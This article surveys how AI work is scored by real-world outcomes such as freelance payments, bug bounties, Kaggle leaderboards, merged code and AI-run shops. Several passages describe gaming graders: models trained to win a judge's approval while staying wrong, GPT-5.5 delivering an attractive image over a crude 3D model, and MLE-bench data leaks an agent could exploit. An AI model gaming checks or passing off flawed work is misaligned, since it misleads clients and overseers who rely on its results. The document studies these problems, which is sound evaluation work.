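# Real-world outcomes as a check on AI evaluations: payments, bug bounties, competitions and merged code

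## What it means to score AI work by real-world outcomes

An AI evaluation gives a system a task and scores the result. The score normally comes from a grader, which can be a person, another AI model or a suite of automated tests. Some kinds of work are also judged outside evaluations. Clients decide whether to pay freelancers, companies accept or reject reports of flaws in their software, contests rank their entrants, and the people who run shared code projects accept or reject proposed changes. Researchers have begun to score AI systems by these outcomes, largely because graders have trouble assessing systems that are better at a task than the graders are.

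### Graders weaker than the systems they score

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that an evaluator is usually expected to be more capable than the system it assesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) marked 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using the answers of a single strong model instead of the official key. This judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones. When the judge got a question wrong, it marked right answers as wrong and gave credit to models that had made the same mistake. Such shared mistakes were common. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

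*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a formula that combines the two errors. The reported score is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, where *a* is the share of a system's answers that are right, *f* is the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, and *m* is the rate at which it rejects right ones. The reported score minus the true score is therefore (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*. A grader that accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects a fifth of right ones would overrate a system that is right 20% of the time by 36 points. The same grader would underrate a system that is right 95% of the time by 16.5 points.

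Zhou also measured how much such flattery can raise a judge's scores. He trained small models on school mathematics to win the approval of a model judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. A panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though it accepted an answer only when all three agreed. Zhou had deliberately held accuracy down by suppressing the models' reasoning, which made the setup more vulnerable than a typical one. When the models could reason, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to about 0.09. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%, but this requires a judge that can solve the problem, and a weaker grader cannot.

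In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts who had contributed those problems then checked their own solutions and found subtle errors. In every such case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

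In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale when physicists audited six benchmarks. On the three that draw on public exercises, the auditors traced 148 of 152 supposed model errors to a faulty question, reference solution or grader. In one case, an automated grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed flawed questions. That increase may be overstated, because for four of the six benchmarks, including this one, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They could therefore find undeserved failures but had little chance of finding undeserved passes.

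### The outcome anchor

An outcome anchor is a result that arises for reasons unrelated to an evaluation and that evaluators use to score AI work or to check other scores. Its independence from the evaluation is the most important part of this definition. For example, a company fixes a security hole because the hole is dangerous, and would fix it even if no researcher were counting fixes.

Payments and merges are useful as scores because whoever makes the decision bears its consequences. A client who pays for bad code loses money and a project that merges it has a fault to repair, but a grader who passes it loses nothing when it later fails. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a related argument that an AI cannot discover strategies an expert undervalues if it is trained on the expert's judgments of actions whose effects are not yet known. They prefer signals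 that come from the effects themselves, and they accept that people can supply these. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports on the taste is measuring a consequence, while an expert who reads the recipe is predicting one. The argument also applies to scoring.

Criterion validity is the long-standing term in measurement theory for what is tested when an outcome is used to check other scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it as whether a score correlates with an external criterion of the thing it is supposed to measure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds that cleaning up a test does not settle whether it has criterion validity. The repaired physics benchmarks, for example, now have better answer keys, but only evidence from outside the benchmarks can show whether high scores on them go with useful work in a physics department.

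### Four venues

A venue is the market, programme, contest or project in which the outcome is decided.

On Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, clients post jobs and freelancers do them for a fee. For fixed-price work, the client deposits the money before work begins. According to Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*, the client then has 14 days from submission to approve the work, ask for changes or pay a reduced amount. If the client does nothing in that time, Upwork treats the work as approved and releases the money. A payment therefore doesn't always show that the client was satisfied, because the client may never have looked at the work.

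A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products. Many companies run theirs through a platform such as HackerOne. Reports first go through triage, an initial check that, according to HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, removes duplicates, reports that need no action and reports that do not apply. The rest go to the company's own staff. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* instructs engineers to verify the triage team's finding themselves before they set a severity score. At Salesforce, a business software company, staff accept a report once they have reproduced the flaw, and pay from a published table, according to Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*. Submitters can also gain or lose reputation points. HackerOne's *Report States* lists a gain of 7 for a flaw that the company resolves, a loss of 5 for a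 report with no valid issue and a loss of 10 for spam.

Competitions come in several kinds. Kaggle is a website for machine learning contests. A host supplies data and a measure of success, and entrants build predictive models. According to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, entrants may submit a limited number of solutions a day and see a public score based on part of the test data. At the end, Kaggle scores two solutions from each entrant on a reserved part of the data, and this private score determines the final ranking. The top finishers receive gold, silver or bronze medals. In a capture-the-flag contest, entrants break into systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable, or solve related puzzles. Each challenge hides a flag, usually a string of text, which Hack The Box's *What is a CTF?* describes as proof that a team has solved the challenge. Teams collect points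 for flags, and the highest total wins. In programming contests, entrants write short programs, which a machine runs on test cases that the entrants cannot see.

An open-source project is software whose code anyone may read and, under its licence, reuse. Outsiders contribute by opening a pull request, which is a proposed change shown line by line against the existing code. A maintainer, who can accept changes and must maintain them afterwards, reads the proposal, often asks for revisions, and then merges it into the project or closes it. A maintainer may refuse correct code because it is hard to read, breaks the project's conventions, or adds a feature nobody wants.

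### The parts of an outcome

Each of these outcomes involves a task, a submitter, a judge, a rule for deciding, something the judge stands to gain or lose, and a delay between submission and decision.

| | Freelance marketplace | Bug bounty programme | Competition | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A job that the client describes and prices | Find a security flaw in the company's products | A problem that every entrant receives | Fix a fault or add a feature |
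| Submitter | The freelancer or agency with the contract | An outside researcher | A registered person or team | Anyone who opens a pull request |
| Decider | The client | Triage team, then the company's staff | A scoring program | A maintainer |
| Rule of decision | The client's satisfaction; silence counts as approval | The flaw is real, new, in scope and worth acting on | Score on hidden data, a matching flag or hidden tests | The maintainer's view of correctness, quality and fit |
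| Stake for the decider | The fee, and work that may not do its job | A bounty spent on nothing, or a hole left open | None in any single entry | Upkeep of the code after the merge |
| Delay | Up to 14 days for each submission | Until staff reproduce the flaw; longer for a fix | Moments for a flag; the close of the contest for a Kaggle ranking | Until a maintainer reaches it; no deadline |

The table is mainly useful for spotting evaluations that use a real venue's name but change part of its setup. An evaluation can keep the venue's task but replace the decider, or keep the decider but remove the stake.

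### How far a grader still decides

Outcome anchors can still depend on a grader's judgement, though captured flags hardly do. In a contest run by MITRE, a US research organisation, teams type the flag into a scoreboard, which accepts or rejects it regardless of what anyone thinks of their method. Programming contests work in much the same way. Kaggle also scores entries mechanically, using hidden test data, although a person chose the measure beforehand and may have chosen badly. A mechanical rule avoids the effects of a judge's taste and fatigue, but it can still be wrong if its designers made mistakes, as the rope tension example shows.

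In a bug bounty, staff can check whether an exploit works by running it, which usually takes less skill than finding the flaw. Bug bounties are therefore well suited to submitters who are more able than the people assessing them. But the company still has to judge whether to act on a report. It can agree that the report is correct and close it without action because it has decided to accept the risk.

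Whether a pull request is merged depends almost entirely on a human judge, the maintainer. Unlike an ordinary grader, the maintainer has a stake in the decision, because they will have to clean up any bad code they merge. A freelance client also has a stake, since their money is at risk, but they may not be able to read the code, and a lapsed deadline may decide the outcome instead of their judgment.

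Having a stake in the work gives people a reason to check it carefully, but not the ability to find its faults. If an AI system delivers work with faults the client can't recognize, the client will pay for it, just as a weak grader would pass it, and will learn of the faults only after the payment has been recorded as a success. Real-world outcomes avoid this problem to the extent that the work's consequences are visible before the decision. They are visible when someone runs an exploit or tests a prediction on unseen data, but much less so when a reviewer reads a thousand lines of code.

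Several well-known evaluations fall outside this scale because they replace one of the parts. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from more than 1,400 Upwork jobs worth $1 million in total. Its prices come from the market, but no client pays for the model's work. Software tests and the original managers' recorded choices determine how much the model is credited with earning. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, kept the real decision-makers but removed their stake in the result. It paid project maintainers to say whether they would merge AI-written changes that were never going to enter their projects, so the maintainers acted as unusually well-qualified graders. For some purposes, this may still be more useful than a real merge, since METR could hide from reviewers whether a person or an AI had written the code.

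### Replay and live submission

An evaluator can use a venue's outcomes in two ways. In a replay, the evaluator gives the AI a task whose real outcome is already on record and scores its work against that record. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) did this with 75 finished Kaggle competitions, placing each AI entry on a saved copy of the final ranking as though it had competed at the time. In a live submission, the AI's work enters a venue that is still open, and the people or rules there decide the outcome.

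Replay is vulnerable to contamination, where a model scores too high because it saw the task, its solution or a discussion of it in training. Old Kaggle contests carry this risk because entrants often publish their winning code. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats such leakage as a central difficulty in evaluating generative AI and recommends competitions as the best available answer. That recommendation fits contests that are still running, because once a contest has closed and its solutions are online, its tasks can leak into training data like those of any other benchmark.

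## Payments for freelance work

Every finished freelance job has a price that a client agreed to pay, so evaluators can use past jobs as a test and score it in dollars. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer did this for programming in February 2025. The Remote Labor Index followed in October 2025 with design, video, architecture and other computer-based work. In both cases, clients had already paid human freelancers for the jobs before any AI attempted them. A few AI agents have also taken money from real customers, mostly by running small businesses.

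### SWE-Lancer

The Upwork jobs that Miserendino and colleagues collected for SWE-Lancer range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features, and each keeps its original price.

In some of the jobs, the model works as a programmer and has to fix a fault in existing software or add a feature. End-to-end tests then operate the changed software as a user would, for example by opening a page, filling in a form and checking what appears. Experienced engineers verified these tests three times. The benchmark credits the model with the full price of the job if its code passes, and with nothing otherwise. Because the tests check only how the software behaves, they can accept a solution quite different from the original freelancer's, but they can also pass code that a client's own engineers would find unreadable.

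In the other jobs the model works as a manager, choosing among competing proposals for solving a technical problem. It earns the price if it picks the same proposal as the manager on the original job, so a model that picks a better one earns nothing. If a job has four proposals, picking at random will also earn a quarter of the money on average, while random code would almost never pass an end-to-end test. Earnings from manager jobs are therefore weaker evidence of skill than earnings from programming jobs.

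The scoring formula is simple. Let *pᵢ* be the price of job *i*, and let *sᵢ* be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. Earnings are the sum of price times pass over all jobs:

*E* = Σ *pᵢsᵢ*

The formula has no room for the revisions and reduced payments that Upwork allows.

When the benchmark came out, the best models failed most of the jobs. OpenAI revised the data in July 2025 so that the jobs no longer needed an internet connection, which had been a main cause of scores varying between runs. Results from before and after that change are not strictly comparable. By February 2026, OpenAI's models were passing most of the programming jobs in the public part of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports 81.4% for the new model, 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6% for GPT-5.2. These figures exclude the manager jobs, and OpenAI gave no dollar total. The public jobs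 had also been available for a year by then, so some may have leaked into training data.

SWE-Lancer seems to have become a secondary test since then. The February announcement put it in the last row of an appendix and discussed four other benchmarks in the main text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a later launch page, opens with results in mathematics, abstract reasoning and hacking. Models already pass four in five of SWE-Lancer's jobs, which leaves little room to distinguish between them.

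### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real payment, because people examine each piece of AI work and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a data company. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 550 past projects from 358 experienced Upwork freelancers, whom they paid an average of $41 per project. After filtering these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240. Clients had paid for most of them, but about 30 came from people who had posted their work online and later supplied a value for it. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, according to the professionals who did the work.

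An agent receives the client's brief and any input files, and must return finished work without asking questions. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's work can pass with small flaws if the professional's version had similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

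Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were accurate, because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every AI result that evaluators had passed, and two of them independently judged 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongly rejected work.

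These evaluators still have no stake in the work, and they spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgment. They also see a professional's finished version, which a client who hired an AI would not have, so they may notice faults that a client would miss. But a client may reject work that satisfies the brief because it lacks something they wanted and never wrote down.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and by mid-2026 the company's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5. In July 2026 Fable 5 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.25%.

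Some of this rise may come from giving the agents more time, better tools and larger budgets. In the first round, agents using the researchers' own desktop setup had an hour by default, and no agent could spend more than $30 on a project. The mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts until the first one had fixed them. The spending limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to use. But these changes probably don't explain most of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suspected that the first setup had held the models back, but noted that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software.

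The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge's pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, which current AI judges do poorly. A client without the right software might also have missed the problem and paid for the work.

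Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published Brand and Burnham's review, which also covers two similar benchmarks. Their main criticism is that the projects are too self-contained. The agent gets everything it needs at the start and submits its work once, whereas real freelancers often have to find out what the client wants, negotiate the details and respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would show that people can delegate well-defined pieces of work to AI, but not that AI can take over whole jobs. They credit the index for using real projects, and they consider its self-contained briefs less of a problem for freelance work than for office work, since freelance projects come with less context.

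The choice of projects also affects the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team or contact with the client, which probably makes the index easier than the whole freelance market. But they also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, and this exclusion makes the index harder. The 15.8% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance jobs that Fable 5 could do.

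### What the price measures

SWE-Lancer's formula gives higher-priced jobs more weight. A model that completed only one $32,000 feature would earn more than a model that completed 600 fixes at $50 each, which total $30,000.

The gap between the two measures has an exact form. If *p̄* is the average price, then

share of the money earned = share of jobs solved + Cov(*p*, *s*) / *p̄*

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *s*), is positive when a model succeeds mostly on expensive jobs and negative when it succeeds mostly on cheap ones. If success is unrelated to price, the two shares are equal.

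The first results of the Remote Labor Index contain real reversals. The project counts below follow from the published percentages of 240.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5, typing commands | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 |
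| GPT-5, using a screen and mouse | 2 | 0.8% | $858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 |

When GPT-5 worked by typing commands, it completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned $322 more. When it used a screen and mouse, it earned the same amount from two projects as Grok 4 did from five. Manus completed the most projects and earned the most money, but its six projects brought in only 1.2% of the available $143,991, so most of them were among the cheaper ones. The agents completed so few projects that a single expensive one could have changed their ranking by earnings.

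Price is a better guide to how hard freelance work is for people than to how hard it is for AI. Brand and Burnham found that freelancers' reported hours rise with their pay. But the Center for AI Safety found that the newer models it tested were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Weighting tasks by price is therefore a poor way to measure how hard they are for an AI, and is better suited to estimating how much spending on human labour the AI might replace.

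Even that estimate assumes that prices would stay the same. In the first round, producing an AI result cost $2.34 on average. If an AI could reliably do a $200 job for a few dollars, competition would probably push the price down, and the AI would earn less than $200. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, autoflation. It is the percentage saved on the whole set of projects when each is done at the human price or the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI result, whichever is lower. If an AI does a $200 job acceptably for $5, the saving on that job is $195. If every AI fails, the saving is zero.

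Both measures also use prices that clients agreed to pay particular people, perhaps after seeing their earlier work. Clients might not pay an AI the same amount. The same limit applies to security tasks that researchers price by their bug bounties.

### Agents that handle real money

VentureBeat reports that Upwork tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as agents on more than 300 jobs that paying clients had posted on its marketplace. Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, said that the agents "aren't that good" on their own but completed far more projects when human experts worked with them. Upwork has a commercial interest in this result because it makes its money from human freelancers, and a completed project is weaker evidence than a payment.

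The choice of jobs can shape such results. Rabinovich also worked with Terzolo, Yi and colleagues on *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, which presents a benchmark built from marketplace jobs. They kept only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone, then had an AI agent judge which were feasible. This filtering gives an agent a fair chance at each job, but it removes the long, vague or staged contracts that require freelancers to manage a client as well as do the work.

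The best-documented cases of AI agents taking payments from customers come from small businesses. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, opened a boutique called Andon Market and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, in charge. Luna had to make a profit while spending less than $100,000, and it chose nearly everything about the shop, including the stock, the interior and the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the business was down $62,000 after about four months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that it was still losing money in September.

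The loss is weaker evidence about Luna's ability than it might seem, because a good human manager might also have lost money on the same lease terms. The rent is $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and Luna's human owners signed that lease. Four months of rent come to $30,000, equal to nearly half the loss. If the shop kept half of every sale after paying for the goods, it would need to sell $15,000 of goods a month to cover the rent alone.

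Luna also made plain mistakes. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close, and that it excused all 27 late arrivals. It eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first needed a reminder of the staff policy it had written. These mistakes surely cost money, but the accounts don't show how much of the $62,000 they explain.

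Human help, by contrast, inflates the result. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the businesses have no human "decision-makers", though people do the physical work. But the founders also helped Luna with permits, and the company formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when necessary. One employee told the *New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. When staff correct a bad decision before it costs money, the agent's accounts improve and the agent gets the credit.

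The same thing happened at a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs put under the charge of Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although there was no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes these details from the company's own account.

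Mona also made some good deals. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they brought in up to a third of it. Income from a few unusual customers doesn't reliably predict income in later months, especially when the café attracts people partly because an AI runs it. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* later put sales at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs, so the early balance is also a poor measure of the café's prospects.

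Customers can also try to make an agent fail. Andon Labs and Anthropic earlier had an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Observer reports that it lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. *Wall Street Journal* reporters later persuaded another AI-run machine to give away its entire stock. These losses reveal a weakness that matters, since any shop may have customers who try to exploit it. But AI company employees and reporters looking for a story probably try harder than most shoppers, so the machines might have earned more elsewhere.

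A single shop's profit depends on the agent's skill, but also on the rent, the location, the customers, the help the agent received and luck. To separate these, an evaluator would need several businesses started on the same terms, some of them run by human managers, and a record of every time a person stepped in. Andon Labs has not run that comparison, but it does monitor its agents' interactions, and its founders say they opened the shop to find out what Luna can and cannot handle rather than to make money. For that purpose, individual decisions are better evidence than profit, since ordering eggs for a café that cannot cook them is a mistake even in a profitable month.

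## Past Kaggle competitions with saved leaderboards

All entrants in a Kaggle competition work on the same problem under the same scoring formula, so the result depends less on circumstances than a single shop's profit does. Kaggle also keeps the final rankings online. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is the main benchmark that uses them.

### How MLE-bench scores an attempt

To build MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They left out Community Competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 that resemble current machine learning work and whose scoring they could reproduce. They estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the last 15 longer. The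 22 easiest competitions also form a cheaper version of the benchmark, MLE-bench Lite.

Kaggle often keeps the test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data, usually setting aside 10% as a new test set and leaving the rest for the agent to learn from. They also wrote a new scoring program for each competition, following the competition's published description.

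An agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions on a computer with one graphics processor (GPU). It can use a tool to check whether the file is valid, but the tool does not reveal the score. The agent must build a model to make the predictions rather than fill in answers from memory, and it may not look up published solutions. To catch cheating, Chan and colleagues use an AI model to read the agent's logs and a plagiarism detector to compare the agent's code with 50 leading public solutions to the same competition.

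Kaggle entrants who keep adjusting their models to raise their public score can fit chance features of the data used to calculate it, then drop in the private ranking that decides the medals. Chan and colleagues noticed this in past entries, so they compare agents with the private leaderboard.

Kaggle awards medals by rank, and the number of medals depends on how many teams entered:

| Medal | Up to 99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 or more teams |
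|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |

The Statoil iceberg competition shows how a score becomes a medal. It scored predictions by log loss, which is zero for perfect predictions and rises steeply for confident mistakes. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.693. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), 3,330 teams took part, and the lowest-ranked gold medalist had a log loss of 0.11374. Under the medal thresholds, the top 16 teams earn gold (10, plus one for every full 500 teams), teams down to 166th place earn silver, and teams down to 333rd earn bronze. An agent that scored 0.110 would earn gold. If it scored 0.120 and 119 teams did better, it would place 120th and earn silver.

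Bronze medals are much easier to earn in small competitions. In a 2013 bird sound competition with 81 teams, a bronze required beating 49 of them, or about 60%. In the iceberg competition, it required beating 90% of the teams.

### Medal rates since 2024

The benchmark's main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. In the first results, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, had the highest rate, 16.9%. It ran in AIDE, a harness designed for Kaggle competitions. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working on the task. The older GPT-4o had a medal rate of 8.7% in AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% in two general-purpose harnesses, which tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes.

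With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview earned at least one medal in 34.1% of them. Chan and colleagues estimated this by running the agent *n* times on a competition, counting the *c* runs that earned a medal, and calculating the chance that a random draw of *k* runs would include at least one of those:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If 2 of 16 runs earned a medal, a single attempt would succeed 12.5% of the time, but a draw of eight would include a success 77% of the time. A competitor who cannot see the test scores could not benefit from this, because they would not know which of the eight attempts had succeeded.

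The best medal rate on the public leaderboard rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a medal rate of 78.2% with only six hours for each competition. Two AI agents took turns working on the same files, each running up to five experiments before handing over. In the last 15 minutes, one of them reviewed the candidates and chose which to submit.

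A month later, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pro² Agent* rates of 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours, or 53 and 57 of the 75 competitions. Their agent keeps a list of what limits its performance and tests one possible fix at a time. They call 76.0% the highest rate reported on the full benchmark, but the October figure is higher by the equivalent of fewer than two competitions.

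Much of the recent progress seems to come from better models. Li and colleagues tested two successive DeepSeek models on 16 of the competitions, using DeepSeek's own harness and a six-hour limit. The medal rate was 16.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 77.1% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Two of three specialised harnesses did better than DeepSeek's with the older model, but all three did worse than DeepSeek's with the newer one, although they had two to four times as long.

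Some published figures use a looser definition of success than the medal rate does. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, but it counts a competition if any of three runs won a medal. The comparable figure for o1-preview is 34.1%, not 16.9%. *ScienceFlow* reports the average of the individual runs separately.

### A medal-level score is not a medal

*Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), which uses MLE-bench Lite, cautions that reaching a medal threshold on the benchmark differs from winning a medal in a live competition. Some differences help the agents and others put them at a disadvantage.

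Where Chan and colleagues split a new test set from the original training data, agents and human entrants are scored on different data. If the new test set is easier, the agent's score rises but the medal thresholds stay the same. Chan and colleagues checked that sample entries and gold-medal entries still scored about as expected, but a small shift can matter where scores are close together. In a May 2022 competition with 1,152 teams, the gold threshold was 0.99823 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the top score was barely above the median. The split can also put agents at a disadvantage, because it leaves them less training data than the original entrants had.

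The benchmark's maintainers acknowledge that mistakes in the prepared data for four of the 75 competitions reveal test answers to the agent or make a nearly perfect score easy. An agent that exploited all four could raise its medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points without any skill in machine learning. They postponed the repairs because changing the tasks would have invalidated the results already on the leaderboard.

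Agents also have newer methods and pretrained models than the original entrants had, but they get a day or less, while human entrants often have weeks or months. Extending the limit to 100 hours raised GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU as with one, and didn't try to use a second. Later agents may make better use of hardware, and by March 2026 the leaderboard's entries had run on machines ranging from a single older GPU to two of Nvidia's much faster H100s.

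The teams on a saved leaderboard also can't respond to a new entry. The iceberg competition had 333 medal places. If 1,000 of its teams had entered the same strong agent, at least two-thirds of them would not have won a medal, but each of those 1,000 entries could count as a medal when compared with the saved leaderboard.

Rank can also be a poor guide to the quality of the work, as in trials by DrivenData, which hosts its own data science competitions. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes giving two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, 24 hours on each of three past contests. Staff told the agents to continue whenever they stopped, but gave no advice about data science.

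In the table below, the final rank is for the version the agent chose to submit, and the best rank is for the best version it made. Progress is 0% for the starter solution DrivenData gives every entrant and 100% for the winning score. The last column applies Kaggle's thresholds to the final rank.

| Contest | Agent | Final rank | Best rank | Progress of final version | Medal by Kaggle's thresholds |
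|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife photographs (573 entrants) | Claude Code | 51 | 20 | 45% | Bronze |
| | Codex | 20 | 11 | 62% | Silver |
| Flu vaccinations (2,277 entrants) | Claude Code | 251 | 251 | 93% | None |
| | Codex | 297 | 297 | 92% | None |
| Children's literacy recordings (37 entrants) | Claude Code | 33 | 19 | −25% | None |
| | Codex | 19 | 12 | 46% | None |

In the flu contest, both agents came within 8% of the winning improvement but would have earned no medal, because more than 200 entrants had done slightly better. Codex made much less progress in the wildlife photograph contest, but its rank would have earned a silver medal. Medals therefore show how an entry compares with the other entries, but are little evidence of whether a client could use the model.

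*MLE-World* (2026) found that ranking two agents by medals can give the opposite order from ranking them by average leaderboard position. The standard AIDE agent earned gold in 11.8% of its runs, twice the rate of an alternative called Fusion. But Fusion produced valid entries more often, and its average position was 10.4 percentile points higher. *MLE-World* therefore ranks agents by average percentile and reports medals only for comparison with other work.

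Clark's trials also show how much the results depend on effort. The agents tended to stop after a few tries unless the prompt gave a score to beat, and they rarely started a training run longer than 15 minutes. When staff had Codex work on the literacy contest for nine days, its best rank improved from 12th to 7th, which would earn a silver medal on Kaggle. Results varied between sessions too, and Clark writes that the same agent could finish in the top 2% or only in the top half.

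### Agent K and the grandmaster comparison

The most ambitious comparison with human competitors came from Agent K, a system built by researchers at Huawei and University College London. *Aviary* (2024) cites their paper under its original title, "Large language models orchestrating structured reasoning achieve Kaggle grandmaster level". Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank, requires five gold medals, among other things.

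The current version of the paper, *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024), makes a more modest comparison. It covers 81 tasks and reports performance worth 9 gold, 8 silver and 12 bronze medals. Only 4 of the golds and 4 of the silvers come from competitions in which Kaggle awards medals. The researchers worked out the others by applying medal standards to competitions that award none. Counting only medals that Kaggle would award, Agent K would have been one gold short of a grandmaster's total, even if it had entered all of these competitions in time.

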